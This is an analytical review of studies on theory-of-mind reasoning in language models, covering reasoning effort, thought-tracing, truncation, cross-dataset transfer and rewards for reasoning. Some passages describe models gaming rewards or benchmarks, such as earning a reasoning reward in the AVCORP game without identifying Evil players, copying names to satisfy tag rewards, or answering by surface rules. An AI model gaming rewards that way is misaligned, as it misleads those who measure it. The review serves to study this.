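OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini have a setting for low, medium or high reasoning effort, which influences how many tokens they write before answering. In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) varied this setting on four datasets: a reworded version of ToMi, 64 conversations from FANToM (also led by Hyunwoo Kim), 200 text questions from MMToM-QA about a person searching a home, and BigToM, a collection of short stories about what people believe and do. For BigToM, they kept only the 249 items on which more than 90% of online raters agreed.

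| Test | o1, low effort | o1, high effort | o3-mini, low effort | o3-mini, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded ToMi | 67.8% | 73.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| BigToM | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.2% | 97.2% |
| FANToM: who can answer the question | 41.5% | 44.8% | 17.0% | 35.8% |
| FANToM: who knows the fact | 51.0% | 63.0% | 11.8% | 33.3% |
| MMToM-QA | 76.5% | 76.5% | 55.0% | 71.5% |

High reasoning effort beat low effort by at least 3 points in six of the ten comparisons and was never more than 0.4 points worse. These results are more favorable to effort than the conclusion Kim and colleagues draw, which is that effort doesn't correlate with performance. On FANToM's strictest measure, though, which requires a model to answer every question about a conversation correctly, they report that o1 did best at low effort and o3-mini never got above 2%. The gains also depend heavily on the model. On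 MMToM-QA, o3-mini gained 16.5 points and o1 gained nothing, but o1 was already ahead at low effort.

Averaging the ToMi results hides a much larger change, so the next table separates stories where the character's belief is false from those where it is true. It also adds GPT-4o with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | False beliefs | True beliefs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
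| GPT-4o, step by step | 76.0% | 58.0% | 67.0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, medium effort | 96.0% | 45.5% | 70.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

When o3-mini's reasoning effort was raised from low to high, its accuracy rose 37 points on false-belief stories but fell 37 points on true-belief ones. With more reasoning, it apparently answered more often as though the character had missed something, whether or not the character had. Always assuming a false belief would score 100% on false-belief stories and 0% on true-belief ones, and o3-mini's scores at high effort were fairly close to that. On a test with only false-belief stories, the extra reasoning would have appeared to improve accuracy greatly.

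Kim and colleagues write that true-belief accuracy falls as reasoning effort rises, but o1's rose from 37.0% to 49.0%, an exception that de Haan and colleagues also point out. Even at its best setting, o1 was wrong on about half of the true-belief questions, which are supposed to be the easy ones.

### Weighing several hypotheses about a character

Kim and colleagues propose an alternative called thought-tracing, which gives the reasoning a fixed structure. It borrows from sequential Monte Carlo, a statistical method that keeps several guesses about something hidden and updates them as evidence arrives. Here the hidden thing is what a character is thinking:

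1. A language model divides the text into states of the world and the character's actions, and works out what the character perceived at each point.
2. It writes four hypotheses about the character's thoughts, each with a weight of one-quarter.
3. As the story continues, it revises each hypothesis to take account of new events.
4. When the character acts, the model rates how likely that action would be under each hypothesis, on a six-point scale from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". The program converts the ratings into weights that add up to 1.
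5. If too much weight is on too few hypotheses, the program draws a new set of four, favouring the heavier ones. If the hypotheses are too similar, the model paraphrases them.

The usual measure for the last step is the effective number of hypotheses, 1 / Σw², where w is each hypothesis's weight. Suppose four hypotheses start with equal weight, and a man keeps opening cupboards, which is 90% likely under one hypothesis and 10% likely under each of the other three. The weights become 0.75 and three of about 0.083, so the effective number is 1 / (0.5625 + 0.0208) = 1.7. This is below the threshold of 2, so the program draws a new set of hypotheses.

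The model then writes a weighted summary of the hypotheses for each point in the story and reads these summaries alongside the text when it answers the question. With the summaries, GPT-4o scored 76.0% on the reworded ToMi, compared with 73.0% for o1 at high effort and 68.3% for DeepSeek-R1, and wrote far fewer tokens than either. On MMToM-QA, o1 scored higher, with 76.5% against 69.0% for GPT-4o with both thought-tracing and step-by-step reasoning. The difference in tokens may be smaller than it looks if the count covers only the finished trace, because the model also writes and rates hypotheses that it later discards.

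The content of the reasoning trace seems to matter more than its length. Thought-tracing raised GPT-4o's score on ToMi by 16.5 points, but the score fell by 16.2 points when Kim and colleagues removed the inference about what the character perceived. Removing the weights on the hypotheses lowered the score by only 4.2 points on ToMi and not at all on FANToM. Most of the benefit on these two datasets therefore came from working out who perceived what, which is the core of belief tracking, rather than from weighing alternative hypotheses. Having the model correct its earlier hypotheses, a common way of using more tokens, lowered the score in most cases.

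Adding free-form reasoning after thought-tracing raised Qwen2.5-72B's score on FANToM from 1.9% to 32.1% but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on ToMi from 74.3% to 61.5%.

### Reasoning and non-reasoning models

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* compares five reasoning models with four that answer without a long reasoning trace. The table lists each Qwen3 model twice, as the same network with reasoning switched off and on. The other pairs are different models from the same company, so they differ in more than reasoning.

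| Without → with reasoning | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 60.7% → 54.7% | 82.2% → 79.2% | 79.7% → 80.3% |
| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7% → 74.7% | 82.2% → 81.7% | 79.7% → 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4% → 54.9% | 78.2% → 74.9% | 76.3% → 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.8% → 48.1% | 70.5% → 64.8% | 67.4% → 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.6% → 68.0% | 73.2% → 71.4% | 75.4% → 77.5% |

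The reasoning models scored higher in every pair on ToMBench and lower in every pair on ToMATO. On Hi-ToM, they scored lower in three of the five pairs, mostly because of the deeply nested questions. DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 by 11 points on first-order questions, but on fourth-order questions it scored 19.6% and V3 scored 60.8%.

V3 answered between 60% and 65% of questions correctly at every order from one to four, but its fourth-order score is less impressive than it seems. The first-departure rule works so well on fourth-order questions that a model that leans towards early locations when it loses track would get some of them right by luck. Part of R1's deficit may therefore come from V3's guesses being right unusually often.

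Gong and colleagues also varied the amount of reasoning within a single model. On Hi-ToM, o3's accuracy fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at the highest. On ToMATO and ToMBench, effort made almost no difference. For models whose traces they could control, they limited the length of the reasoning and forced an answer at the limit by inserting the marker that ends the reasoning. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 70.6% on Hi-ToM, compared with 48.1% without the limit and 55.8% without reasoning.

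The best limit varied by model and dataset, so Gong and colleagues looked for a rule that adapts to each question. Their slow-to-fast method counts how often the model writes "wait", a sign that it is about to recheck its work or change its approach. When the model is about to write it a third time, the program inserts an instruction to choose an answer by intuition. On Hi-ToM, this raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 from 57.1% to 70.1% and that of Qwen3-8B from 48.1% to 55.7%, but Qwen3-32B gained only 0.2 points. On ToMBench, the method did not help most models and lowered one model's accuracy by 3 points.

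The two modes of Qwen3-32B also differed in which questions they answered correctly. Of the 240 fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM, both modes got 58 right, only the reasoning mode got another 49, and only the non-reasoning mode got another 39. A perfect method of choosing between the modes would have got 146 right (61%), compared with 107 for the reasoning mode alone. This overstates the practical gain, because some of the 88 correct answers that only one mode gave will have been lucky guesses. Running one mode twice with the answer options in a different order would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

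### Long traces or unfinished ones?

Gong and colleagues conclude that prolonged reasoning hurts performance on complex theory-of-mind tasks. Part of their evidence is that DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM mostly came with very long responses. That alone doesn't show that length causes errors, because hard questions lead to both long traces and mistakes. In the same data, the long wrong responses were concentrated on the most deeply nested questions, as one would expect if difficulty explained both the length and the errors.

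The association between length and accuracy also depends on the dataset. Kim and colleagues found that wrong answers used more tokens than right ones on ToMi, but on MMToM-QA right answers used about as many tokens as wrong ones, or more.

The experiments with effort and token limits are better evidence because they change the amount of reasoning on the same questions, but a cap on response length may have caused some of the errors. Gong and colleagues limited each response to 2,048 tokens wherever the model allowed it. R1's errors form a large peak at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is about where that limit would have cut R1 off, since English text normally has about 4 to 5 characters per token. A response cut off in the middle of its reasoning contains no final answer and would probably be scored as wrong. Gong and colleagues don't report, in the paper or its appendix, how they scored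 such responses or how many there were.

The other results fit this explanation too:

- With a limit on thinking, the program forces an answer, so no response ends without one. Qwen3-32B did best on Hi-ToM with a limit of 2,000 tokens. If the run without a thinking limit still stopped at 2,048, the shorter limit saved at most 48 tokens of thinking, and its main effect would have been to guarantee an answer.
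- Slow-to-fast helped Qwen3-8B much less than the fixed limit did, by 7.6 points instead of 22.5. It forces an answer only after repeated uses of "wait", so a trace without them could still run out of room.
- OpenAI counts hidden reasoning towards a response's token limit. If the 2,048-token limit applied to o3, a high-effort run could have used it up before answering.
- More effort did no harm on ToMATO and ToMBench, where traces are shorter and fewer of them would reach the limit.

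Truncation could explain R1's entire gap with V3 on fourth-order questions only if about two-thirds of R1's responses were cut off (1 − 19.6/60.8 = 0.68). The peak in the data is large enough to make that possible, but the paper gives no count of truncated responses.

Some of the findings survive even if truncation was common. It can only lower the scores of models that write long traces, so the reasoning models' lead on ToMBench is safe, and so are the 49 fourth-order questions that only Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode answered correctly. The 39 that only the other mode answered are less secure. Qwen3-8B's 70.6% with a limit is still 15 points above its score without reasoning, and the forced answer protects that result from truncation. The same goes for what happened when Gong and colleagues asked non-reasoning models to work step by step, since a cut-off would only have hidden some of the benefit.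 DeepSeek-V3 rose from 66.5% to 72.3% on Hi-ToM and Qwen3-32B from 52.5% to 64.7%. (Both started a few points below their scores in the main comparison, so small differences in this study deserve little weight.)

These results are good evidence that some reasoning beats none on Hi-ToM, but they do not show that R1, o3 and Qwen3-8B did worse because their reasoning was too long. An easy way to settle this would be to repeat the test with a limit of, say, 8,192 tokens and report how many responses reached it.

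Gong and colleagues' explanation for the harm also fits the results poorly. They suggest that theory of mind, unlike mathematics, has few intermediate results that a model can check, so long reasoning accumulates noise. This is plausible for ToMATO, where a question may concern how someone feels about a friend's money troubles. But the harm appeared on Hi-ToM, where checking is easiest because a program computes every answer and a model can check each step by rereading who was in the room.

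If accuracy on Hi-ToM really does decline with longer reasoning, a more likely cause is that the model has more chances to depart from the dataset's assumptions. For example, it may drop the assumption that Gracie expects the tomato to stay in the bucket.

### Newer models

The models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025. Work published in 2026 covers newer models, but not yet the leading ones of late 2026.

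Longer reasoning no longer improves accuracy on simple false-belief questions, because the models tested already answer them correctly. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated how likely a character was to look in each container. GPT-5 assigned close to 100% to the container that matched the character's belief at low, medium and high reasoning effort. In tests by de Haan and colleagues, Claude got full marks on first- and second-order Sally–Anne stories with reasoning on or off. On longer stories about who knew what about whom, it scored 100% with reasoning and 92% without. Reasoning helped most clearly on their altered stories, such as the one about the mislabelled shoe box.

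Reasoning also didn't help on a harder task, which left more room for improvement. *OmniToM* (2026) has models list the beliefs in a story and then label them. On 21 human-annotated stories, Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 score for listing beliefs was 65.3% without thinking and 64.6% with it. F1 combines the share of the beliefs that the model found with the share of its entries that were right. On the labels, Gemini scored 93.0% without thinking and 92.9% with it, while GPT-5 scored 92.0% at low effort and 92.5% at medium. With so few stories, a small benefit could easily go undetected, but a large one should have been visible.

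The best-controlled study tests how models interpret what speakers mean, which is close to belief tracking but not the same. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 open and seven closed reasoning models on sentences such as "Some boys play". Most people infer that the speaker believes not all the boys play, although the sentence would also be true if they all did. For models with a thinking switch, the researchers compared the same network with thinking off and with thinking that stopped naturally, up to a limit of 8,192 tokens. They counted only responses that gave an answer, so a response cut off before answering didn't count as a mistake.

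Thinking made the readings of "some" or "or" more literal in 30 of the 40 open models. GPT-5 inferred "not all" from "some" 21 percentage points less often at its highest effort than at its lowest, while DeepSeek-V4 changed in the opposite direction. In Qwen3-8B, thinking limited to 128 tokens raised the share of "not all" readings by 37 points, while unrestricted thinking lowered it by 28. Thinking also improved Qwen3-8B's understanding of indirect answers to questions by 17.5 points on one dataset, so it did not make the model generally worse at understanding people.

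Neither reading of "some" is a mistake. More thinking can therefore change how a model interprets a text without changing how well it reasons. If the answer key accepts only one interpretation, such a change will raise or lower measured accuracy. This could partly explain the results for o3-mini on ToMi and o3 on Hi-ToM.

Kim, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, examined reasoning length using questions about who is looking at or gesturing towards whom in videos. Average trace length and accuracy were uncorrelated across the models they compared (r = 0.039). This is weak evidence, because even if the figure covers all 16 models in their main comparison, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.52, and models that write long traces differ from the others in many other ways. A comparison within one model is more informative. Qwen3.5-9B scored 43.0% in its ordinary mode and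 31.7% in its thinking mode. But a model that has misjudged where somebody is looking can't correct that by writing more, so the result may not carry over to stories, where everything the model needs is in the text.

### Training that lengthens traces

DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, and R1's traces grew longer during reward training on mathematics and other subjects. Comparing the two therefore gives some idea of how that training affects theory of mind. R1 did better on ToMBench and worse on ToMATO, by 3 to 4 points each, and the large difference on Hi-ToM is hard to interpret because of the output limit. These results give no evidence that learning to write long mathematical arguments also teaches a model to track beliefs.

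Studies that trained models on theory-of-mind stories also found little sign that longer reasoning improves accuracy. Lu and colleagues' small models improved while their reasoning traces got shorter. The 7-billion-parameter models kept long traces but scored no higher on Hi-ToM than they did with answer-only training. Zhong and colleagues found that reasoning helped on OpenToM, but they compared it with no reasoning rather than comparing longer traces with shorter ones.

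The missing experiment would vary trace length in a model that has had reward training on these stories. It could use Kou and colleagues' method of cutting the model's own trace after a set number of tokens and forcing an answer at each cut. Applying this method to the 7B-1M model's account of the tomato story would show whether the model needs to write down the departures and moves before it can answer. If accuracy rose as the trace covered more of the relevant events, the model would probably be using what it writes to track them. If the model already answered "red envelope" after the first few words, the rest of the trace would be unnecessary for that answer, even if it followed the characters carefully.

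## Transfer to new datasets and untemplated stories

A model that has learned to track beliefs should also track them in stories unlike its training data. How strongly success on new stories supports belief tracking depends on how those stories differ from the training stories.

| What is new | What stays the same | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The prose | The events, their order and the logic of the answers | Raw to infilled ExploreToM; OpenToM stories moved to a hospital |
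| The template | People entering, leaving and moving objects | Hi-ToM and ExploreToM to ToMi |
| The plot and the writer | Objects that may have moved unseen | Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM to OpenToM; OpenToM to ExploreToM |
| The kind of text | The need to work out what somebody thinks or feels | OpenToM to the dialogues in ToMATO; one set of human-written questions to another |

Many reported gains involve none of these changes. Oh and colleagues, for example, trained and tested their models separately on each of four datasets.

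### The same events in new prose

Lu and colleagues trained models on raw ExploreToM stories and tested them on both raw stories and infilled ones, which lack the raw stories' fixed sentence patterns. After training, their 7B-1M model scored 92.3% on the raw stories. Its score on the infilled stories rose from 41.5% to 77.2%. Most, but not all, of the improvement therefore carried over to the infilled stories.

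The infilled stories are only slightly harder in themselves than the raw versions. GPT-4o's accuracy falls from 67.4% to 62.5%, and DeepSeek-V3's barely changes. But all ten models that Lu and colleagues trained, five with rewards and five on answers alone, lose 15 to 21 points, so part of what they learned evidently depends on the wording.

The accuracy that remains after infilling may not come from belief tracking. Infilling keeps the events, so in the thrift store story the plastic bin is still the last container that anyone puts the typewriter in. A model can still answer correctly by naming the last container, or the only room if the question asks for a room. According to the audit by Zhong and colleagues, rules like these correctly answer 91% of ExploreToM's questions about places, so a model could score 77.2% using only such rules.

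A shortcut could even explain the loss. The infilled version of that story mentions cardboard boxes against the walls. If a description like that came after the last move, a model that answers with the last container mentioned could name part of the scenery. Lu and colleagues could learn more from their existing results by counting only the infilled questions about false beliefs, where naming the object's final container gives the wrong answer.

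Written reasoning made almost no difference on the infilled stories, where accuracy averaged over the five model sizes was 74.7% after reward training and 74.6% after answer-only training.

Zhong and colleagues found that moving stories to new settings lowered scores more for answer-only models than for reward-trained models with reasoning. They had GPT-5 move the household stories of OpenToM, which are written in natural prose, to a hospital, a museum and an airport or aircraft cabin without changing who knew what. The reward-trained model with reasoning fell from 89.1% to an average of 88.2%, and the answer-only model fell from 83.1% to 76.0%. On the video dataset MMToM, they trained on scenes in apartments and tested on five other settings, including ancient Egypt and the Wild West. Reward training with reasoning fell from 83.3% to 80.9%, and answer-only training from 74.3% to 67.0%.

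The answer-only model may have learned associations with particular household objects and places, which would not help with a story set in a museum. The reward-trained model depends much less on such details. But the rewritten stories keep the original plot, as infilled stories do, so a rule about the plot would still work on both.

### A new template

On ToMi, which none of their models had trained on, Lu and colleagues found large gains. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

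| Model | Untrained | Reward | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 29.4 | 54.3 | 77.8 |
| 1.5B | 54.1 | 75.9 | 76.3 |
| 3B | 47.8 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| 7B | 54.7 | 74.0 | 80.9 |
| 7B-1M | 54.9 | 81.1 | 81.1 |

The trained 7B-1M model scored far above GPT-4o's 62.0%. But allowing for rounding, the answer-only models matched or beat the reward-trained ones at four of the five sizes, and the 0.5B model scored 24 points higher without reasoning. Learning to write a reasoning trace didn't help these models adapt to a new template.

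ToMi's template is also similar to Hi-ToM's. In a ToMi story printed by Oh and colleagues, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to a pantry. The sentences have the same form as Hi-ToM's, with phrases such as "exited the patio" and "moved the sweater to the pantry". Noah will look in the bucket, because the sweater was there when he left. The earliest-departure rule and belief tracking both give this answer, so a model that had learned the rule on Hi-ToM could apply it here without change.

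An accuracy of 81% is less impressive on ToMi than it looks. Two of the six questions about each story ask only for facts. If the test set contains all six in equal numbers and the model gets every factual question right, it needs only

(6 × 0.811 − 2) / 4 = 72%

of the belief questions to reach its score, where guessing between two containers would give 50%.

### Seven training mixtures and one held-out dataset

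Sarangi and Salam ran a harder test. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on every combination of Hi-ToM, FANToM and infilled ExploreToM stories, with 900 questions from each, and used OpenToM only for testing. They chose the longer-story version of OpenToM and balanced the correct answers so that a model couldn't gain by favouring a common label. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with italics for datasets the model trained on.

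| Trained on | ExploreToM | FANToM | Hi-ToM | OpenToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reasoning step by step) | 57.5 | 27.0 | 44.4 | 59.2 |
| Hi-ToM | 56.9 | 18.5 | *82.9* | 59.9 |
| FANToM | 54.4 | *91.5* | 41.7 | 59.9 |
| ExploreToM | *85.1* | 14.5 | 37.1 | 60.0 |
| Hi-ToM and FANToM | 59.5 | *93.0* | *71.7* | 61.8 |
| Hi-ToM and ExploreToM | *83.2* | 24.0 | *81.2* | 61.2 |
| FANToM and ExploreToM | *79.0* | *91.0* | 42.5 | 56.9 |
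| All three | *81.1* | *92.0* | *81.2* | 59.4 |

On OpenToM, the seven trained models average 59.9%, less than a point above the untrained model. With 600 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so even the best score, 61.8%, could differ from the untrained model's by chance. The model trained on all three datasets did no better than the models trained on one.

Leaving out OpenToM, eight of the nine scores on datasets that a model hadn't trained on are below the untrained model's. The largest fall is on FANToM after training on ExploreToM, from 27.0% to 14.5%. The FANToM questions are two-choice questions about false beliefs, so the trained model gave the wrong answer, usually the fact that the character had missed, about 85% of the time. Training on ExploreToM may have taught it to report the facts, as the last-container rule does. But training on Hi-ToM, where reporting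 the facts is often wrong, also lowered the FANToM score, to 18.5%, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The model trained on Hi-ToM scored 77.5% on that dataset's second-order questions, which test nested beliefs. On OpenToM's second-order questions about exactly where an object is, it scored 42%, compared with 44% for the untrained model. None of the seven models scored above 46%.

The Hi-ToM model seems to have learned something narrower than either belief tracking or the earliest-departure rule, since both should have transferred to OpenToM. In an OpenToM story that Zhong and colleagues describe, Gael and Ruben see some grapes in an envelope, Ruben leaves, and Gael hides the grapes somewhere else. The question is where Gael thinks Ruben thinks the grapes are, and the answer is the envelope, where they were when Ruben left. A general form of the earliest-departure rule works as well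 here as in the tomato story. What the model learned may be tied to Hi-ToM's sentence patterns or its list of options. That would also explain its success on ToMi, where the sentences are nearly the same.

Only training on FANToM produced any hint of transfer. It raised accuracy on OpenToM's first-order location questions from 79% to 90%, and on Hi-ToM's first-order questions from 65.8% to 72.5%. Second-order accuracy fell by 3 points on OpenToM and 11 points on Hi-ToM. The model may have become more willing to attribute ignorance to a single character without being able to nest one belief inside another. With so many comparisons, though, a few differences of this size would appear by chance.

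Sarangi and Salam also tracked accuracy over ten passes through the training data. It kept rising on the training datasets but stayed flat on the others. Stopping training earlier would therefore not have improved transfer, though it might have if the model had first learned something general and then overfitted.

For the version published in 2026, Sarangi and Salam changed the title from a statement that small models don't learn a generalizable theory of mind to the question of whether they can learn a robust one. In the new abstract, they acknowledge that accuracy on held-out datasets sometimes improves, but add that these improvements come unpredictably during training and don't extend to other held-out datasets. This is also a warning about other studies. If held-out scores fluctuate, a researcher who saves many versions of a model and reports the one that does best on a new dataset will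 find transfer where there is none. Sarangi and Salam avoided this problem by choosing their versions by accuracy on the training datasets' validation questions.

### Training on OpenToM instead

Zhong and colleagues tested transfer in the opposite direction by training the same base model on OpenToM and evaluating it on two other datasets. They averaged the results over three runs.

| Method | ToMATO | ExploreToM |
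|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| Answers only | 56.8% | 63.5% |
| Reward, with reasoning | 70.4% | 71.0% |

Reward training with reasoning improved scores on both ExploreToM and ToMATO. Answer-only training barely changed the ExploreToM score and lowered the ToMATO score by nearly 11 points. Some of that drop may be due to the answer format rather than theory of mind. OpenToM's answers are short labels or places, while ToMATO's questions are multiple choice with four options, and a model trained only to give OpenToM's kind of answer may be bad at choosing among options. Zhong and colleagues caution that the datasets differ in their labels and question templates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the transfer of theory of mind.

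The larger gain is on ExploreToM, but it is harder to interpret because Zhong and colleagues had flagged that dataset for shortcuts. They object only to training on it, and testing on it is reasonable if the model has had no reason to learn the shortcuts. But a model trained on OpenToM has made two passes through 2,800 questions on stories about objects that change places. If this training made it better at finding where an object ended up, its ExploreToM score would rise whether or not it had improved at tracking beliefs. Separate scores for ExploreToM's true and false beliefs would distinguish these two explanations.

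OpenToM's plots limit the claim further because they are close to the Sally and Anne story, even though the prose is free-form. In the four stories that Zhong and colleagues describe most fully, two people find an onion, some grapes, a banana or a plum in a container, and one of them moves it. The only questions are whether the other person noticed and what that person thinks of it. In a fifth story, from Oh and colleagues, the food is a pear. Going from OpenToM to ExploreToM therefore changes the number of characters, the wording and the length of the plot, but both datasets are about objects that someone may not have seen being moved.

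The same simplicity affects another of Zhong and colleagues' tests, in which they trained only on first-order questions and tested on second-order ones. The table gives the OpenToM results as percentages.

| Second-order question | Untrained | Answers only | Reward, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the object where it started? | 51 | 76 | 84 |
| Exactly where is it? | 33 | 44 | 59 |
| Consequences | 53 | 76 | 80 |
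| Average | 45.7 | 65.3 | 74.3 |

The reward-trained model leads by 9 points on second-order questions when neither model has trained on them. It leads by about 10 when both have, so its advantage is no larger on an unfamiliar order than on a familiar one. Without second-order training, each method achieves roughly two-thirds of the improvement it gets from training on both orders (68% with reasoning, 62% without).

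Some of this transfer doesn't require second-order reasoning. In one story, Joseph walks in as Sergio moves a banana out of a cupboard, and the question is whether Joseph thinks that Sergio thinks it is still there. The answer is no, and Joseph doesn't think it is there either. In a two-person story with a single move, what the observer thinks the mover believes will normally match what the observer believes. An observer who saw the move knows that the mover knows about it, and one who missed it assumes that nothing has changed. A model can therefore ignore Sergio's name in the question and answer the first-order question about Joseph. This shortcut works for both of the second-order questions that Zhong and colleagues print.

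Ignoring a name gives the wrong answer when the question starts with the mover. For example, Gael, who moved the grapes, knows that they are no longer in the envelope but thinks that Ruben believes they are still there. Scoring these questions separately would properly test whether the model can track nested beliefs. Its 59% on exact locations suggests that it hasn't mastered this, since training on both orders raises that score to 85%.

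On ToMATO, training on first-order questions raised second-order accuracy from 62.2% to 84.8% for the reward-trained model, which used reasoning, and to 81.7% for the answer-only model, which did not. About three-quarters of this 3-point difference comes from questions about knowledge, where the reward-trained model scored 87.8% and the answer-only model 76.5%. The rest comes from small leads on intentions and beliefs. The two models scored the same on desires and emotions.

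### How far the training data explains the disagreement

Sarangi and Salam found no transfer, while Zhong and colleagues found some. Zhong and colleagues would attribute the difference to the datasets, since Sarangi and Salam trained only on ones that had failed the audit. The results support this well, because both groups found that training on ExploreToM lowers accuracy on Hi-ToM by a similar amount. The amount of data probably doesn't explain the difference, because Sarangi and Salam trained one model on 2,700 different questions from all three datasets, almost as many as Zhong and colleagues took from OpenToM.

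The learning rate is harder to rule out. Zhong and colleagues used a rate 40 times higher and a different algorithm. Nobody has trained a model on OpenToM with Sarangi and Salam's settings, or trained one on Hi-ToM and tested it on ToMATO.

The disagreement may also be smaller than it seems. Without the ExploreToM result, Zhong and colleagues' evidence of transfer to another dataset is a 2.9-point gain on ToMATO, while the best of Sarangi and Salam's seven models gained 2.6 points on OpenToM. Zhong and colleagues' gain is more likely to be real, because their published percentages fit a test set of about 2,160 questions, which would give a standard error of about 1 point. Better training data seems to produce a little transfer where there was none before, but the gain is only 13% of the gain from training on ToMATO itself (67.5% to 90.0%).

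### Dialogue and questions written by people

Of the datasets on which Zhong and colleagues tested their model, ToMATO differs most from the training data, since its dialogues have no hidden objects and its questions cover emotions and intentions. However, language models wrote the dialogues in both ToMATO and FANToM.

Wu and colleagues ran the closest test on human-written material, training two Qwen3 models on 700 questions written by experts. Their full method rewards both the reasoning and the right answer, but they also trained a version that rewards the right answer but not the reasoning. The table shows that version's accuracy, in per cent, on six datasets it wasn't trained on.

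| Test | 4B, untrained | 4B, trained | 8B, untrained | 8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA (everyday social situations) | 74.5 | 73.2 | 77.3 | 77.7 |
| EmoBench (emotions) | 53.1 | 64.2 | 59.2 | 69.7 |
| MotiveBench (motives) | 84.4 | 85.3 | 68.8 | 88.9 |
| SimpleToM (predicting behaviour from beliefs) | 54.1 | 89.6 | 61.8 | 94.3 |
| TactfulToM (white lies) | 45.8 | 42.7 | 46.6 | 48.6 |
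| Hi-ToM | 56.2 | 52.8 | 55.0 | 62.3 |

The 8-billion-parameter model improved on all six datasets, much broader transfer than the other studies found. The 4-billion-parameter model improved on three and got worse on three. Its average gain was 6.6 points, but only 0.8 without SimpleToM.

The striking SimpleToM result may not reflect belief tracking. Every story in that dataset involves something a character doesn't know, and Wu and colleagues' training questions include many events that a character doesn't observe. A model that had learned to expect ignorance would therefore score very well without checking who saw what. Adding versions of the stories in which the character does know would reveal this shortcut, as ToMi's true-belief stories did for o3-mini. The 20-point gain on MotiveBench is also suspect, because the untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 79.3% with its thinking switched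 off. Something was going wrong in its thinking mode on that test, and training may only have fixed that problem.

Training barely changed scores on SocialIQA, which crowdworkers wrote, but both models gained more than 10 points on EmoBench, which is also hand-written. Human authorship therefore doesn't by itself prevent transfer. All six tests are multiple-choice, like the training questions, so none of them shows whether the models can answer without a list of options.

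Hou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ToM-Synth*, argue against training on benchmarks because it produces narrow overfitting. They instead built training data by systematically combining social factors into 6,912 units with four questions each, or 27,648 questions in all. Reinforcement learning on this data improved the scores of models of several families and sizes on tests of theory of mind, emotional intelligence and social common sense, and more data produced larger gains. The models also got better at mathematics, science and logic, which makes the cause of the social gains less clear, because a model that has become more careful in general will do better on social questions without having learned anything specific about beliefs.

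There seem to be no published tests of these reward-trained models on recorded conversation between people. Such a test would avoid the plots that nearly all these datasets share and any habits language models have when writing about ignorance and surprise. It would also be expensive, because someone would have to ask the speakers what they knew, whereas a program or prompt fixes what each character knows in a generated story.

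## Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

An answer reward gives the same score to a response that names the last container and one that works out what Evelyn saw, if both answers are right. GRPO also gets no training signal from a question that every response gets right. A second reward, for something in the trace that a shortcut wouldn't produce, could solve both problems. Suppose all eight responses correctly name the plastic storage bin, but only two track Evelyn's belief, and a reliable check adds 1 point to those two. They score 4 points and the other six score 3. The mean is 3.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so those two get an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. Training would then favour tracking even when the shortcut gives the right answer.

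The hard part of rewarding reasoning is checking it reliably. *AVCORP* (2026) gives an example from a game in which some players are secretly Evil. The researchers first based part of the reward on whether the model wrote hypotheses about every player and chose between Good and Evil. The model could earn full marks on that part without identifying the Evil players, so the researchers switched to scoring its choices against the players' true roles.

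### Naming whose mind the question is about

Zhong and colleagues sorted their model's mistakes and found that about half came from losing track of the right character or object, so they tried rewarding the model for stating whose belief the question asks about. For each level of nested belief, the model writes a pair of tags, one for the person who holds the belief and one for whoever or whatever the belief is about. For "Where does Gracie think William thinks the tomato is?", the pairs would be Gracie and William, then William and the tomato.

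The total reward is R = R_accuracy + R_format + R_tom, where

R_tom = 1 if âₖ = aₖ and t̂ₖ = tₖ for every level k from 1 to K, and 0 otherwise.

Here aₖ and tₖ are the correct holder and target at level k, and âₖ and t̂ₖ are the model's. The model loses the full point if it gets any name wrong at any level, because one mix-up can ruin the rest of the reasoning.

With the tags, accuracy rose from 89.1% to 90.6% on OpenToM and from 90.0% to 91.9% on ToMATO. If confusion about characters and objects causes half of the mistakes, eliminating it would add about 5 points on each dataset, so the actual gains were well under half of what was possible. Zhong and colleagues don't report whether this kind of mistake became rarer. They found that replacing GRPO with a variant called DAPO, without the tags, gave 90.8% on OpenToM and 91.1% on ToMATO, so the tags improved OpenToM accuracy no more than a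 routine change of algorithm did.

A program can check the tags exactly, but the tags contain no information about what anyone saw. The names are in the question, so a model can get the extra point by copying them in order and then answer with the earliest-departure rule, which uses the same names. Once every response in a group has the right tags, the extra point cancels out of the advantages and has no further effect.

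### Stages, content and length

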